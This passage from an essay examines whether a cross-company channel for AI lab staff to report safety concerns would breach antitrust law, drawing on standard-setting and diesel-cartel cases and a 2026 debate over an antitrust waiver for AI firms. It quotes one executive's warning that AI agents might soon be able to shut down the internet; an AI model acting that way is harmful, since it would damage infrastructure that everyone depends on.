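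The steel companies claimed that plastic might give off toxic fumes in a fire. They recruited 230 people to join the association, paid for their trips to its annual meeting, and told them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury found the companies liable even though they hadn't broken the association's rules. The Supreme Court refused to treat their campaign as protected lobbying, because a private association that includes people with a financial interest in the result is not a legislature, even if legislatures copy its rules.

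Cases like this are difficult because the fumes might have been a real danger. A rule that every developer must run a $2 million test before each release might also be justified. Each test would cost 0.4% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 20% for a start-up with $10 million. A body dominated by large companies has little reason to look for a cheaper test.

The Forum admits only companies that can show a record of safety and the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. These criteria suit a forum for experts, but if the Forum ran a reporting channel on the same terms, staff at a small developer might have nowhere to report. Under the European guidelines, a standard is generally acceptable if any competitor can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access is on fair terms. A channel could meet most of these conditions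 by accepting reports about any developer and charging fees in proportion to revenue. It would be harder to make compliance voluntary, since a channel isn't much use if its members can ignore it.

Large companies can also agree to do too little. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to avoid competing on clean diesel engines. All three could clean exhaust gases better than the law required, but they assured each other that they wouldn't. AI companies could do something similar if they met to discuss a reported testing shortcut and concluded that none of them needed to repeat the test. A channel can reduce this risk by sending warnings to each company separately and letting each decide what to do.

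### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down and warned that within as little as six months AI agents might be able to shut down the internet. He wrote that the American government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them slow development together.

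Ferguson responded within days, stressing that he was giving a personal opinion and not naming Anthropic. He said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once, because the regulations would keep out new competitors and the exemption would let the existing ones cooperate (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Gomez made a similar complaint as a smaller competitor. The opinion article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

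Others think the companies already have the permission they are asking for. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said competition law doesn't forbid genuine collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, sees several existing ways to cooperate, with different degrees of protection (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

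The best argument for a waiver is that official reassurance protects a company only from legal action by the officials who give it. Private plaintiffs and state governments can still sue, and Mondaq expects that some private plaintiffs may. Company lawyers who fear triple damages may forbid even harmless conversations, which can delay safety work as much as a court order would.

Most competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, so they aren't a representative sample of the profession. One expert conceded that some firms might avoid useful cooperation out of fear, but didn't think this justified a special law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. A third was troubled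 by the idea that agencies might accept less competition in return for more safety, and cited the *Professional Engineers* decision against it.

### Which objections apply to a reporting channel

Much of this argument is about agreements to slow down, which have little to do with Ana. Such an agreement would restrict what the companies produce and when they release it, which is close to the centre of what section 1 forbids. Whether the danger from AI justifies an exception is a hard question. A channel doesn't restrict anyone's output by taking one engineer's report, questioning her company and telling her the answer. If her company then delays the launch, it has made that decision alone, and Mondaq notes that each company remains free to pace its own models.

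The channel would become a slowdown agreement if its members promised to stop a launch whenever it found an unresolved complaint. Ana might want exactly that. A company would take less legal risk by making its own promise, for example by stating in its safety framework that it will not launch while a serious report is open. Several companies could make the same promise independently. If they negotiated the wording together, they would have an agreement among competitors and would need a good defense if accused of restricting output.

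Ferguson's warning applies more to the Standards Authority than to a channel, because the authority would write rules. It would also apply to a channel if customers or governments treated membership as a sign of safety and small developers could not join or afford it. The most direct objection to a channel is that commercial secrets could leak, because that risk would begin with the first report.

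These risks are modest enough that a channel probably doesn't need a waiver. Its organisers could instead describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000 the department gave such a letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted energy companies to exchange information about cyberattacks. The institute had promised to keep prices and other commercial matters out of the exchange.

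An AI body could describe who would read reports, what they would delete, what the members would see and how a punished company could appeal. The letter would not stop a private lawsuit, but a judge might take it into account. The procedure can also take months, and one of the Chamber's experts, who favoured such letters, asked for "prompt (!)" replies.
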